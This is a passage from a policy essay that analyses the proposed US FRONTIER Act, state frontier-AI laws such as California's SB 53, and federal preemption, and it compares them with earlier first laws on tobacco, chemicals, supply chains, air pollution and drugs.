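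Obernolte and Trahan published their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days, and undergo twice-yearly audits by licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but let them regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

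The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful on balance because it would preempt state laws.

### What the FRONTIER Act adds

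The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. The one on catastrophic risk became the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on 23 July. The table compares its text with the closest duties in state law.

| Subject | Closest state law | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Each company writes, publishes and follows its own | The same, but the Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
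| Compliance audit | Illinois: every year from 2028 | Every year, starting within a year of enactment |
| Incident reports | New York: 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 to law enforcement if danger is imminent |
| Loss of control of a model | California and New York: an incident only if someone is hurt or killed | Always an incident |
| Outside check of whether safeguards are adequate | None | At least every six months for the largest developers |
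| Emergency suspension of a model | None | The Secretary of Commerce may order it |
| Maximum civil penalty | California: $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation of the reporting, audit and assessment duties, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order, with each day counted separately |

The audit clause closely follows the one in Illinois, which came from an early New York text. New York dropped the clause in 2025, but it has now reached a bipartisan bill in Congress. This borrowing from state law fits the stepping-stone claim, but the bill also includes a section that would stop states from extending that law.

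The twice-yearly assessment goes further than any state law. It applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. An IVO would judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

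That standard could permit substantial risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. The bill also does not require a developer to make the changes that the developer's IVO recommends. The developer must say what it will do, and the IVO must say whether that is adequate, though later regulations could require more.

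If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison. But no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

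The FRONTIER Act does not require companies to build the ability to shut a model down. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require this. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing, even though the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. The FRONTIER Act has no such exclusion for loss of control.

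### What states would lose

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. This would write the already-regulated argument into federal law. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the section "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies".

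The bill does not define "new". The word could mean any duty that state legislatures create after the federal act passes, in which case today's state laws would survive but states could not add duties to them. Or it could mean any duty the federal act does not contain, in which case courts might also strike down parts of existing laws. On either reading, California could not make its voluntary verification scheme compulsory, New York could not pass the audit bill that died in committee in 2026, and New York's new office could not impose the additional reporting requirements that the RAISE Act lets it create.

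States would keep more power than under the June draft. Section 9 does not mention shutdown, safety standards or whistleblower protection, so California could arguably still require companies to show that they can shut a model down. It could not require an outside verifier to test that ability, because outside checks are one of the three areas Section 9 covers. A state could set a safety standard, but it would have to rely on its own officials to check whether companies met it. Companies would probably ask courts to strike down such standards for conflicting with the federal scheme.

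The bill's federal duties would apply only to developers of models above the 10^26 threshold, but Section 9 would bar states from imposing duties on anyone who builds an AI model. If a smaller model proved able to help make a biological weapon, federal law would not require its developer to publish a safety framework, and no state could require one either. Commerce officials could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Newsom objected in 2024 that a law about large models might miss dangerous small ones, and that objection is much more serious when states cannot regulate the models that federal law misses.

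The June draft's ban on state rules would have expired after three years. The ban in the introduced text covers fewer subjects but would last until Congress repealed it. Some critics still object to the June version. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia opposed a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

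### Whether a federal law would strengthen or freeze the rules

Supporters argue that one strong national law is better than three weak state laws. Nat Purser, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had opposed the June draft, was more reserved in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

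Applying state-style rules nationwide would add little by itself, because the largest developers already follow California's law and sell the same models everywhere. Most of the gain would come from provisions no state has enacted, above all the check on whether safeguards are adequate and the power to suspend a model.

Companies also want a single set of rules to save money. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association assumed. The FRONTIER Act would achieve little of any such saving, because the association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and at that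 point California's was the only one on frontier developers.

Events in 2026 give some support to the fear that a federal ceiling would freeze the rules. The sponsors' June draft set a 15-day deadline for reporting an incident. By July the sponsors had shortened it to 72 hours, and in November California's experts proposed 48 hours. If Congress had enacted the June draft immediately, 15 days might still be the national rule, and states would have had trouble shortening it.

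The FRONTIER Act is less rigid than that, because officials would review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year. But those officials work for the president, whose administration called a Utah disclosure bill unfixable. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary who writes the requirements. If the under secretary wrote weak requirements, states could not make up for them with their own audits or disclosure rules.

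Section 9 has no separate starting date, so it would bind states as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. If courts read "new" broadly, some state duties could lapse before the federal ones began.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

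The accord could easily become an argument against legislation. Every company that San Francisco Public Press listed as covered by SB 53 signed it, and in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, full participation in a voluntary programme reduced support for a strict rule the most. It is unclear whether officials have used the accord against the FRONTIER Act. Trump had been trying to stop state AI laws since the previous year, so he did not need the accord as a reason. It did not satisfy Lieu, who said on 9 November that Congress could pass his shutdown bill before the end of the year.

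### From a ceiling to a floor

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote by the full House in December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

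A federal floor would remove the main objection to the bill, but courts would have to decide which state laws are stricter. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI development in three years would be a large developer in California. It would not be one under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because it had spent less than $1 billion. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over the same three years would be large under the federal bill but not in California. Each law is stricter for one of the two companies, so the revised bill would have to say whether judges should compare whole laws or single duties.

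A floor also offers less to people who want fewer rules. The original bargain gave Democrats audits and Republicans preemption. Without preemption, Trump has little reason to sign, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Based on the majorities Lau and colleagues report, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

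### Whether the state laws caused federal inaction

Legislative fatigue is a poor explanation for why Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026. Fatigue would mean that members of Congress declined to act because the states had already dealt with the problem. The administration and its allies have mostly complained that states regulate too much, and the attempted moratorium shows that this opposition predates SB 53.

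The state laws may even have made a federal bill more likely. Obernolte wanted preemption and had to offer something in return for a Democrat's support. If states had passed nothing and seemed unlikely to, preemption would have been worth little to him or to the industry, and Trahan would have had less to trade for audits. The first laws would have helped here by being inconvenient, rather than by providing evidence or precedent. Nobody can say how much this effect mattered, since Mythos appeared in the same months and Trahan gave Mythos as her reason.

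Each new state law makes preemption more valuable to companies, so they should be willing to accept stricter federal duties in exchange for it. States that keep legislating therefore give their allies in Congress more bargaining power, but they also make it more likely that Congress will bar states from exceeding the federal requirements.

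## First statutes that were followed by long inaction

In 1965 Congress imposed a modest requirement on the cigarette industry and barred other authorities from requiring more, roughly as Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would do for AI. No federal agency gained power over cigarettes themselves for another 44 years. Congress took 40 years to overhaul its 1976 law on toxic chemicals. The UK introduced supply-chain disclosure in 2015 and did not promise a stronger duty until November 2026.

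A long delay after a first law does not show that the law caused it, and anyone who looks for slow cases will find some. These histories are useful mainly for what people said and did during the delay. In some, officials or judges treated the first law as a reason not to go further. In others, a preemption clause, a court ruling or a powerful industry would have delayed further action anyway.

### The cigarette warning of 1965

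In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, responded with a rule requiring warnings on packs and in advertisements. The FTC first wanted the label to state that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*.

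The companies took the matter to Congress. Okamoto's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965* describes how the big manufacturers had already put aside their old rivalry to respond to the first fall in cigarette consumption, which came in the 1950s after the press reported research on the dangers of smoking. Their lobbyist was Earle Clements, a former senator from Kentucky, whom EBSCO's *Federal Law Requires Cigarette Warning Labels* credits with creating the industry's legislative strategy.

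The resulting act required each pack to say "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It also prohibited any other health warning on packs, according to CDC's *Legislation*, and prevented anyone from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969. Health groups denounced it as too weak. A historian Friedman interviewed for History.com said that getting Congress to preempt agencies became the tobacco industry's overall strategy.

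With this weak law, Congress overrode a stronger rule that the FTC had already adopted, whereas SB 53 replaced no comparable measure.

The companies also used the warning in court. They argued that smokers had known the risk since 1966 and had chosen to take it, and that no state court could punish a company for failing to say more than Congress required. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court partly accepted the second argument. It held that federal law blocked claims that the companies should have put stronger warnings in their advertising after 1969, though smokers could still sue for fraud or broken promises. According to a Congressional Research Service report, lower courts continued to disagree about which claims federal law blocked. The Supreme Court returned to the question in *Altria Group v. Good* (2008).

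An even clearer example of the already-regulated argument came from a dispute over federal power. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by 5 to 4. One of the majority's main reasons was that Congress had already created its own scheme for tobacco through a series of laws, starting with the one that required a warning label in 1965.

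### What happened when the ban on warnings expired

Congress returned to the issue after 1965. Its ban on requiring warnings in advertising was due to expire in July 1969, and both the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, signalled that they would act once it expired. Congress had to pass a new law or leave the matter to the two agencies.

Congress passed a second act, which President Nixon signed in April 1970. It strengthened the warning on packs and banned cigarette advertisements from radio and television. But it also barred states, with no expiry date, from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, and it imposed a second temporary ban on FTC action. Warnings reached print advertisements in 1972, through an agreement between the FTC and the manufacturers. According to EBSCO, the second ban was expiring at the time.

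The temporary bans led to further action, while the permanent one lasted almost unchanged for 39 years. In the bargaining model, an expiry date changes what happens if there is no agreement, and in 1969 the alternative to a new law was strict rules from two agencies. The FRONTIER Act as introduced narrowed the June draft's ban on state rules but dropped the ban's three-year expiry date, a trade that people who want stricter AI rules later have reason to be wary of.

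Congress itself took until 2009 to give the FDA authority over tobacco, a delay that the permanent ban doesn't explain. Senator John McCain's 1998 bill would have given the FDA that authority, but it would also have raised cigarette prices, and the companies paid for a large advertising campaign that attacked it as a tax increase. The bill died in the Senate. The House passed an FDA bill in 2008, but the Bush administration threatened a veto and the Senate never voted on it. The industry's strength and a hostile president explain most of the delay, whether or not the 1965 label contributed.

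The FDA finally gained authority over tobacco in 2009. Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency at the time, and Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette company, supported the bill. The same law loosened the ban on state rules about cigarette advertising. States may now restrict the time, place and manner of the advertising, though not its content, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 1334 (Preemption)*.

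### A chemicals law that was hard to use

In the early 1970s the US government had no list of the chemicals that American companies made and used. Congress began debating a law in 1971, but objections from both industry and environmental groups led to a long stalemate, according to *Toxic Substances*, a history by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Alumni Association. In 1976, an election year, Congress accepted several compromises as it was about to adjourn and passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA).

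TSCA went beyond transparency. Under it, the EPA could order companies to test chemicals, and it could restrict or ban those that posed an "unreasonable risk", but the conditions on using these powers were a problem.

About 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without a safety review. The EPA could order tests on one of them only after finding that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that it was entering the environment or reaching people in substantial amounts. The first finding was hard to make without the tests. Companies had to notify the agency before making a new chemical, but did not have to supply a basic set of safety data.

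Creager writes in *To Test or Not to Test* that TSCA's supporters pointed to new laboratory tests for genetic damage as a way to screen chemicals systematically for cancer risk. But the act did not require these or any other new tests of commercial chemicals. The EPA was also supposed to publish information on health effects, but companies routinely claimed that it was confidential business information. SB 53 creates a similar risk by letting developers redact trade secrets themselves.

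To restrict a dangerous chemical, the EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. To justify a ban, it had to provide evidence both that the ban would save lives and that milder measures, such as a warning label or a limit on certain uses, would not be enough. The EPA spent about a decade on asbestos and in 1989 ordered a phase-out of most products containing it. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the order, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. After the ruling, the agency almost entirely stopped trying to ban existing chemicals under the act.

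California's legislators should consider this history, because the experts who advised Newsom in November 2026 recommended a similar condition for emergency shutdown orders. Restraint is reasonable when the state can shut off a company's product, and such an order, unlike the asbestos rule, would take effect before a court reviewed it. But officials might hesitate to use the power at all if judges required them to rule out every milder option during an emergency.

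### Why Congress left it alone

The asbestos ruling explains why the EPA did little with TSCA after 1991, but Congress could have changed the standard the next year. Congress added sections to the act on asbestos in schools in 1986, radon in 1988 and lead paint in 1992, without changing its core provisions. Each section dealt with a danger that the public could recognise, which fits Downs's bursts of attention better than a belief that the government had finished regulating chemicals.

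In 2005 Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill to overhaul the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), and he kept trying until his death in 2013. A Senate committee approved one version in 2012 on a party-line vote, but it never reached the floor. Republicans and chemical companies considered its safety standard unworkable. In 2013 Lautenberg agreed to a compromise with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, but some Democrats objected that it would override stricter state laws. The recorded disputes were mainly over how strict a federal standard should be and how much power to leave the states, rather than whether TSCA was good enough.

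Congress eventually passed the reform in 2016. The Environmental Defense Fund's timeline, *Legislative history of chemicals policy reform*, records a House vote of 403 to 12 in May and a Senate voice vote in June.

Divided government is a weak explanation for the delay. Democrats held both chambers and the presidency in 2009 and 2010 without passing a reform, while a Republican Congress and a Democratic president passed one in 2016. A change in the industry's position explains the timing better. The American Chemistry Council, its main trade association, began calling for a modernised law in 2009, when several states were writing chemical rules. The final act removed the least-burdensome condition and made the EPA review existing chemicals, but it also limited states' power to regulate chemicals themselves. The Conversation's *Will the new toxic chemical safety law protect us?* notes that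 the act passed with the industry's support and divided environmental and public health groups. Trahan and Obernolte's first bargain over AI was much the same, offering audits in return for preemption.

The already-regulated argument may still have helped TSCA's defenders during the earlier decades. Opponents of reform could truthfully say that the EPA had the power to ban dangerous chemicals, and answering them meant explaining a legal standard that few voters had heard of. SB 53 supports this argument less because it doesn't authorize anyone to ban a model.

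The evidence that prompted reform also came largely from outside the act. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, attributes the growing calls for a new law to research on the risks of chemical exposure (Denison 2017). TSCA was supposed to generate such information but produced little. A first law that does not force companies to disclose much can therefore delay the evidence that would justify a second, even if no one is reassured by the first.

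### California's supply-chain law

Supply-chain laws are a closer match for SB 53 because they rely on disclosure. California passed the first in 2010. Since 2012, the law has required retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have more than $100 million in worldwide receipts to disclose on their websites what they do to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains. Companies must cover five subjects, including supplier audits and staff training, but a company that does nothing on a subject can comply by saying so.

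As with SB 53, only the Attorney General can enforce the duty. He can ask a court for an order but not a fine. Fifteen years later, when Newsom signed SB 53, the law still required only disclosure. In 2021, Congress went further on one part of the problem by barring imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang unless the importer proves that the goods were made without forced labour. The federal law responded to reports of abuses in Xinjiang, and it is hard to see how California's website statements either helped or delayed it.

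The 2010 law gave companies a defence that legislators probably did not intend. In 2015 shoppers sued Nestlé under California's consumer laws, saying it should have told them that some of the fish in its cat food probably came from forced labour. A federal judge dismissed the case, *Barber v. Nestlé*. He reasoned that the legislature had already considered what companies must disclose about forced labour and had chosen the limited statements required by the 2010 law, so courts could not use general law to demand more. An appeals court later upheld the dismissal on other grounds.

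One of the shoppers' claims relied on the Unfair Competition Law, which Attorney General Bonta is now using against OpenAI. SB 53's clause on cumulative duties may not be enough to protect his suit, because the 2010 law also had a clause preserving remedies under other laws, which did not save the shoppers' case. Bonta's case is still stronger than theirs because he does not accuse OpenAI of publishing too little.

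### The UK Modern Slavery Act

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires organisations with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on slavery in their business and supply chains. They can comply by stating that they have taken no steps. If they publish nothing, the only sanction is a court order sought by the government, and the law firm Linklaters was not aware of any minister ever having applied for one.

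Compliance was poor. In 2019, an independent review for the government by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Baroness Butler-Sloss reported an estimate that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. Companies had submitted about 13,000 statements to the government's registry by 2024, but that count is weak evidence of the statements' quality. Mondaq's *Modern Slavery Act* points out that a statement could lawfully address none of the topics the act suggests.

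In 2016, Baroness Young of Hornsey, an independent member of the House of Lords, introduced a modest bill to tighten section 54. It would have extended the duty to public bodies, made the government list the companies covered, and barred companies that ignored the duty from public contracts. The minister, Lord Keen, replied that it was "too early to suggest that we should be tinkering with the legislation", according to the record of the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Modern Slavery (Transparency in Supply Chains) Bill [HL]* (2016).

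He had a point, because the first companies had come under the duty only in March of that year and nobody had compliance figures. But waiting for evidence works only if somebody collects it, and Keen also said the government had never intended to set up a central monitoring system. It would rely on consumers, campaigners and rival companies to notice who was not complying. Butler-Sloss asked how ministers would know which companies the law covered.

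Keen also argued duplication, saying that public bodies did not need the new duty because the Human Rights Act and procurement rules already applied to them. Neither requires a statement about slavery in supply chains, so the bill was not redundant if the test is whether a rule adds a duty. Butler-Sloss asked why a human rights regime that was good enough for the government was not good enough for private companies.

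Young's next bill, introduced in 2017, got no further than the first. The government then consulted on stronger reporting in 2019 and promised in its response to change section 54 "when parliamentary time allows". In 2022 it announced a Modern Slavery Bill in the Queen's Speech, the list of planned laws that opens each session of Parliament. It never introduced the bill, according to VinciWorks' *UK parliament modern slavery report shows UK has not kept up*.

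### The "crowded landscape"

In November 2023 Young introduced a much stronger bill, which would have required companies and public bodies to prevent human rights and environmental harms in their supply chains, backed by civil liability and criminal penalties. The debate took place in May 2024, and the record in Parallel Parliament's *Commercial Organisations and Public Authorities Duty (Human Rights and Environment) Bill [HL]* (2023) is probably the best direct evidence for the fatigue claim in any of these cases.

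Lord Offord, the minister, said the Modern Slavery Act sat alongside a wider set of initiatives, such as rules on timber, procurement and financial reporting. He argued that the bill would therefore enter "a crowded landscape" and confuse businesses with competing requirements. None of the rules he listed imposed a general duty to prevent abuses in supply chains, so he was using the number of existing rules to argue against a new one that did something different.

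Offord also said that evidence for mandatory due diligence, a duty to look for abuses and act on them, was extremely limited, and that the government would watch how other countries' laws worked. Eight years earlier, Keen had wanted to wait for evidence about disclosure. Offord blamed the delay in the government's own promised reforms on a lack of parliamentary time. Young found this "quite bizarre", since the government had promised them five years before.

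The explanations for inaction on cigarettes and chemicals do not fit section 54 well. It did not stop Parliament from going further, no court had weakened it, and a Conservative government could have passed a stronger law, at least after winning a large majority in 2019. Industry was also divided. Peers named Tesco, John Lewis, Sainsbury's and Microsoft among companies that wanted mandatory due diligence, mostly so that less careful competitors could not undercut them.

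Fatigue is more plausible here, though the public and the bill's sponsor showed little sign of it. Peers cited a YouGov poll in which four-fifths of UK adults supported such a law, so the 2015 act had not satisfied the public, although many of those polled had probably never heard of it. Young, the sponsor, kept bringing bills. Only ministers cited existing law, and they may have used it to justify a decision they had reached for other reasons. Conservative ministers disliked adding to businesses' costs, and Labour's spokesman, Lord McNicol, apparently did too. He supported the bill's principles but withheld his party's vote because of the burden it might impose. The bill died when the government called an election later that month.

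### Where the UK stands in 2026

Labour won that election and took another two years to act. On 30 June 2026 it introduced the Immigration and Asylum Bill, which would make companies cover six topics in their statements or explain why they have nothing to report. Mondaq's *Reform Of UK Modern Slavery Act's Supply Chain Reporting Regime* puts the proposed maximum penalty at £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is greater. If SB 53 had a similar cap, a developer with $10 billion in revenue could face a $100 million penalty, compared with $1 million per violation now. BCLP's *Modern slavery compliance* (2026) reported that the reforms were not yet in force in mid-November.

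This bill strengthens disclosure, but the Solicitors Journal observed that companies would still have no legal obligation to find and prevent forced labour. On 4 November, the business secretary similarly told Parliament that the existing framework was "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures" (Reynolds, 2026, *Responsible Business Conduct*). He promised to make businesses with a turnover above £350 million identify, assess and address abuses in their operations and supply chains. A regulator could order companies to withdraw goods made with forced labour.

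This is still only a promise. The government had published no draft bill and had not decided which regulator would enforce the duty or what the sanctions would be, according to National Law Review's *UK Government Confirms Plans for Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence*. The government is aiming for December 2027, when an EU ban on products made with forced labour takes effect.

Foreign pressure seems to have mattered more than anything the statements revealed. The Commons business committee had pressed for change since a hearing at which the Chinese retailer Shein would not say whether its products contained Chinese cotton. The US administration then cited the UK's weak safeguards to justify new tariffs, according to UK Parliament's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026). France, Germany and Norway had also passed due diligence laws while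 the UK waited. The statements still helped, because their poor quality gave a series of parliamentary committees a concrete failure to cite, and officials plan to build the new duty on existing reporting instead of adding more.

### What SB 53 has in common with these laws

The table compares the main causes of delay in each case with the position of SB 53 and the laws modelled on it.

| Cause | Cigarettes, from 1965 | Chemicals, from 1976 | UK supply chains, from 2015 | Frontier AI, from 2025 |
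|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Blocked other warnings and, from 1970, state rules on advertising | A dispute over it delayed reform | None | California and Illinois block local rules; a federal bill would block some state ones |
| Court rulings | Limited lawsuits and FDA power | Made bans very difficult | None of importance | None yet |
| Industry | United at first, divided by 2009 | Opposed until about 2009 | Divided | Divided in 2026 |
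| Divided government | At times | At times, including when reform passed | No | In Congress and the White House from 2027, not in California |
| Officials or judges treating the first law as enough | Yes, in the Supreme Court in 2000 | Possible, but other causes explain more | Yes, ministers in 2016 and 2024 | Not California's leaders in 2026 |

SB 53 is most like section 54 in its design. Both require companies to describe their own practices, set no standard for those practices, and rely heavily on outsiders to read the descriptions. If SB 53 failed in the same way, developers would publish frameworks with little substance, the state would rarely enforce the law, and officials would respond to each proposal for audits by asking for more time to see how the law was working.

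California's law has some advantages over the UK's. A developer must follow the framework it publishes and can be fined if it doesn't. SB 53 also covers only five or so large developers, so a journalist can check in an afternoon whether each has published one, while the UK government would not list the thousands of companies its law covered. The yearly reports to the legislature from 2027 will at least provide an occasion for the review that Keen kept putting off. But outsiders can't easily see whether a company follows its framework, just as shoppers can't see the conditions in a factory in Xinjiang.

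In all three fields, stronger rules advanced once an important part of the industry wanted them. Philip Morris backed the 2009 tobacco law, chemical companies backed the 2016 reform, and in November 2026 techUK, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the UK's due diligence plan. OpenAI and Anthropic began backing audit rules less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53. But companies that support a law also help to write it, and the concessions in the tobacco and chemical laws included limits on what the states could do.

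## First statutes that were followed by stronger laws

The US Congress passed a weak law on air pollution in 1967 and a strong one in 1970. Congress took 32 years to move from policing drug labels to requiring proof that new drugs were safe, and acted only after a medicine had killed more than a hundred people. The European Union passed a modest law on corporate reporting in 2014 and a much broader one in 2022. In 2024 it added a duty for companies to prevent abuses, but it then cut back both the 2022 and 2024 laws before most of the companies concerned had to comply.

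A strong law can follow a weak one for unrelated reasons, so these three sequences do not by themselves prove the stepping-stone claim. A first law deserves credit only for things later lawmakers could not easily have had without it, such as data, experienced officials or organised supporters. It may also leave a patchwork of local rules that makes companies want a single national law.

### Air pollution, 1963 to 1970

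Congress passed its first air pollution law in 1955, to fund research. The Clean Air Act of 1963 authorised a national programme and more research, and the Air Quality Act of 1967 added enforcement procedures for pollution that crossed state lines, according to the EPA. Under the 1967 act, the federal health department published criteria describing each pollutant's effects, and states had to set air quality standards that conformed to them (EBSCO), but there was still no national limit on pollutant levels in the air.

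The Clean Air Act of 1970 required national limits and made states write plans for meeting them. It also set emission standards for new factories and power plants but exempted existing ones.

President Nixon signed the 1970 Clean Air Act on 31 December 1970, and the EPA announced the first national standards for carbon monoxide and other pollutants only four months later, on 30 April 1971. The agency could move that quickly because federal scientists had already published criteria for most of the pollutants, and many of its officials had worked on air pollution at the health department before Nixon created the EPA. The state plans also had a head start because Congress carried over the planning system from the 1967 act, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*. This is good evidence that the earlier, weaker laws helped the 1970 act work sooner.

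They don't explain why Congress acted in 1970. Concern about the environment rose quickly at the end of the 1960s, and about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day that April. Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival at the next election, each wanted credit for a tough bill. Downs had this surge of interest in mind when he wrote about the issue-attention cycle. Congress also replaced a weak water pollution law with a much stronger one in 1972, which suggests that a broad change in opinion was behind both the 1970 and 1972 laws. But water also had weak first laws, so the comparison can't show that Congress would have passed strong laws without them.

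The people in charge largely did not treat air pollution as a settled issue once a law had passed. When President Johnson signed the 1967 act, he called for even greater attention to the problem, according to the Byrd Center's *West Virginians Lead the Fight to Prevent Air Pollution*.

Differences among state rules also mattered. EBSCO says the main purpose of the 1967 act was to stop states from setting their own standards for new cars. That may be too strong, given how much else was in the act, but carmakers clearly had reason to want one standard. Congress exempted only California, which had started regulating first. The act preempted state rules, much as the 1970 ban on state rules about cigarette advertising did, yet a stronger national law followed within three years. This preemption restricted the states but left Congress free to act. It may even have increased the pressure on Congress,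 because most states could no longer set their own standards for new cars.

Johnston (2014) argues in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* that older, heavily developed states were already moving towards regulation, and that federal minimum standards gave them an advantage by imposing costs on less developed and less polluted states. If he is right, some of the pressure for the 1970 act came from state rules rather than from the weak federal laws before it. The argument probably applies less well to AI, because a factory can escape a state's pollution rules by moving, while a developer that moves its offices out of California will still want to sell its models there.

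### Drugs, 1906 to 1938

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded products, but companies could sell new medicines without approval. Paul Wax, a toxicologist quoted in The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, said that safety "wasn't part of the equation".

Harvey Wiley, who ran the government's Bureau of Chemistry, expected enforcement to be fairly gentle. According to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, he thought his chemists would find violations by testing products and explain them to the offenders, who would then correct them. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act covered false statements about a drug's ingredients but not false promises of a cure. The next year Congress extended the act to false promises of a cure, but only when the government could prove intent to defraud. It then left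 the drug rules largely unchanged for 26 years.

The 1906 act's main contribution was to give a staff the job of regulating. By the early 1930s the bureau's regulatory work had passed to the FDA, whose officials knew from experience which practices the law did not let them stop. FDA's *Part II* describes how the agency found a receptive audience once Franklin Roosevelt became president. The agency wanted authority over cosmetics and medical devices, a ban on false claims about cures, a clear right to inspect factories, and control of advertising. Journalists and consumer groups supported it. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, credits him with documenting how its officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence. Pierson's theory of policy feedback predicts that an agency given work by a first law will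 behave this way.

The officials had also collected evidence: products that had injured or killed people but were still legal. They put these on public display in 1933. *How did the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act come about?*, an archived FDA page, attributes the political will for a new law partly to national outrage over such products. The page may overstate the officials' influence, since an agency's history of itself is likely to give its staff a leading role.

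Either way, they could not get a bill passed quickly. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* is a book-length study of the five years of interest-group conflict before the 1938 act.

In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide that contained a poisonous solvent. The company had not tested the product for safety, and no law required it to. According to The Scientist, 71 adults and 34 children died. Federal officials could seize the medicine only for mislabelling, because the word "elixir" on the label implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't.

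Mothers of the victims wrote to Roosevelt, and women's organisations pressed for the strongest possible law, according to ACSH, an advocacy group. Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. The Cry Wolf Project's *Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* calls it the first law to require that drugs be tested before sale. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and the agency could block its sale.

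The deaths probably changed the law's content as well as its timing. Proof of safety before sale became the act's most important rule on drugs, but the FDA's history does not list it among the main requests from the early 1930s. Without the poisoning, Congress might eventually have passed a bill on cosmetics, labels and inspections. But Congress had an experienced drug regulator to give the new power to only because of the 1906 act, and might otherwise have needed much longer than eight months to respond.

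It is harder to say whether the 1906 act also caused some of the delay. Without it, Congress might have passed a stricter law in the 1920s, or it might have passed nothing, since the presidents of that decade had little interest in regulating business.

### EU corporate reporting, 2014 to 2026

The EU's 2014 reporting law was a directive, which member states must write into national law. It required large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees to report on environmental matters, the treatment of workers, human rights and corruption. They had to describe their policies, the results and the main risks.

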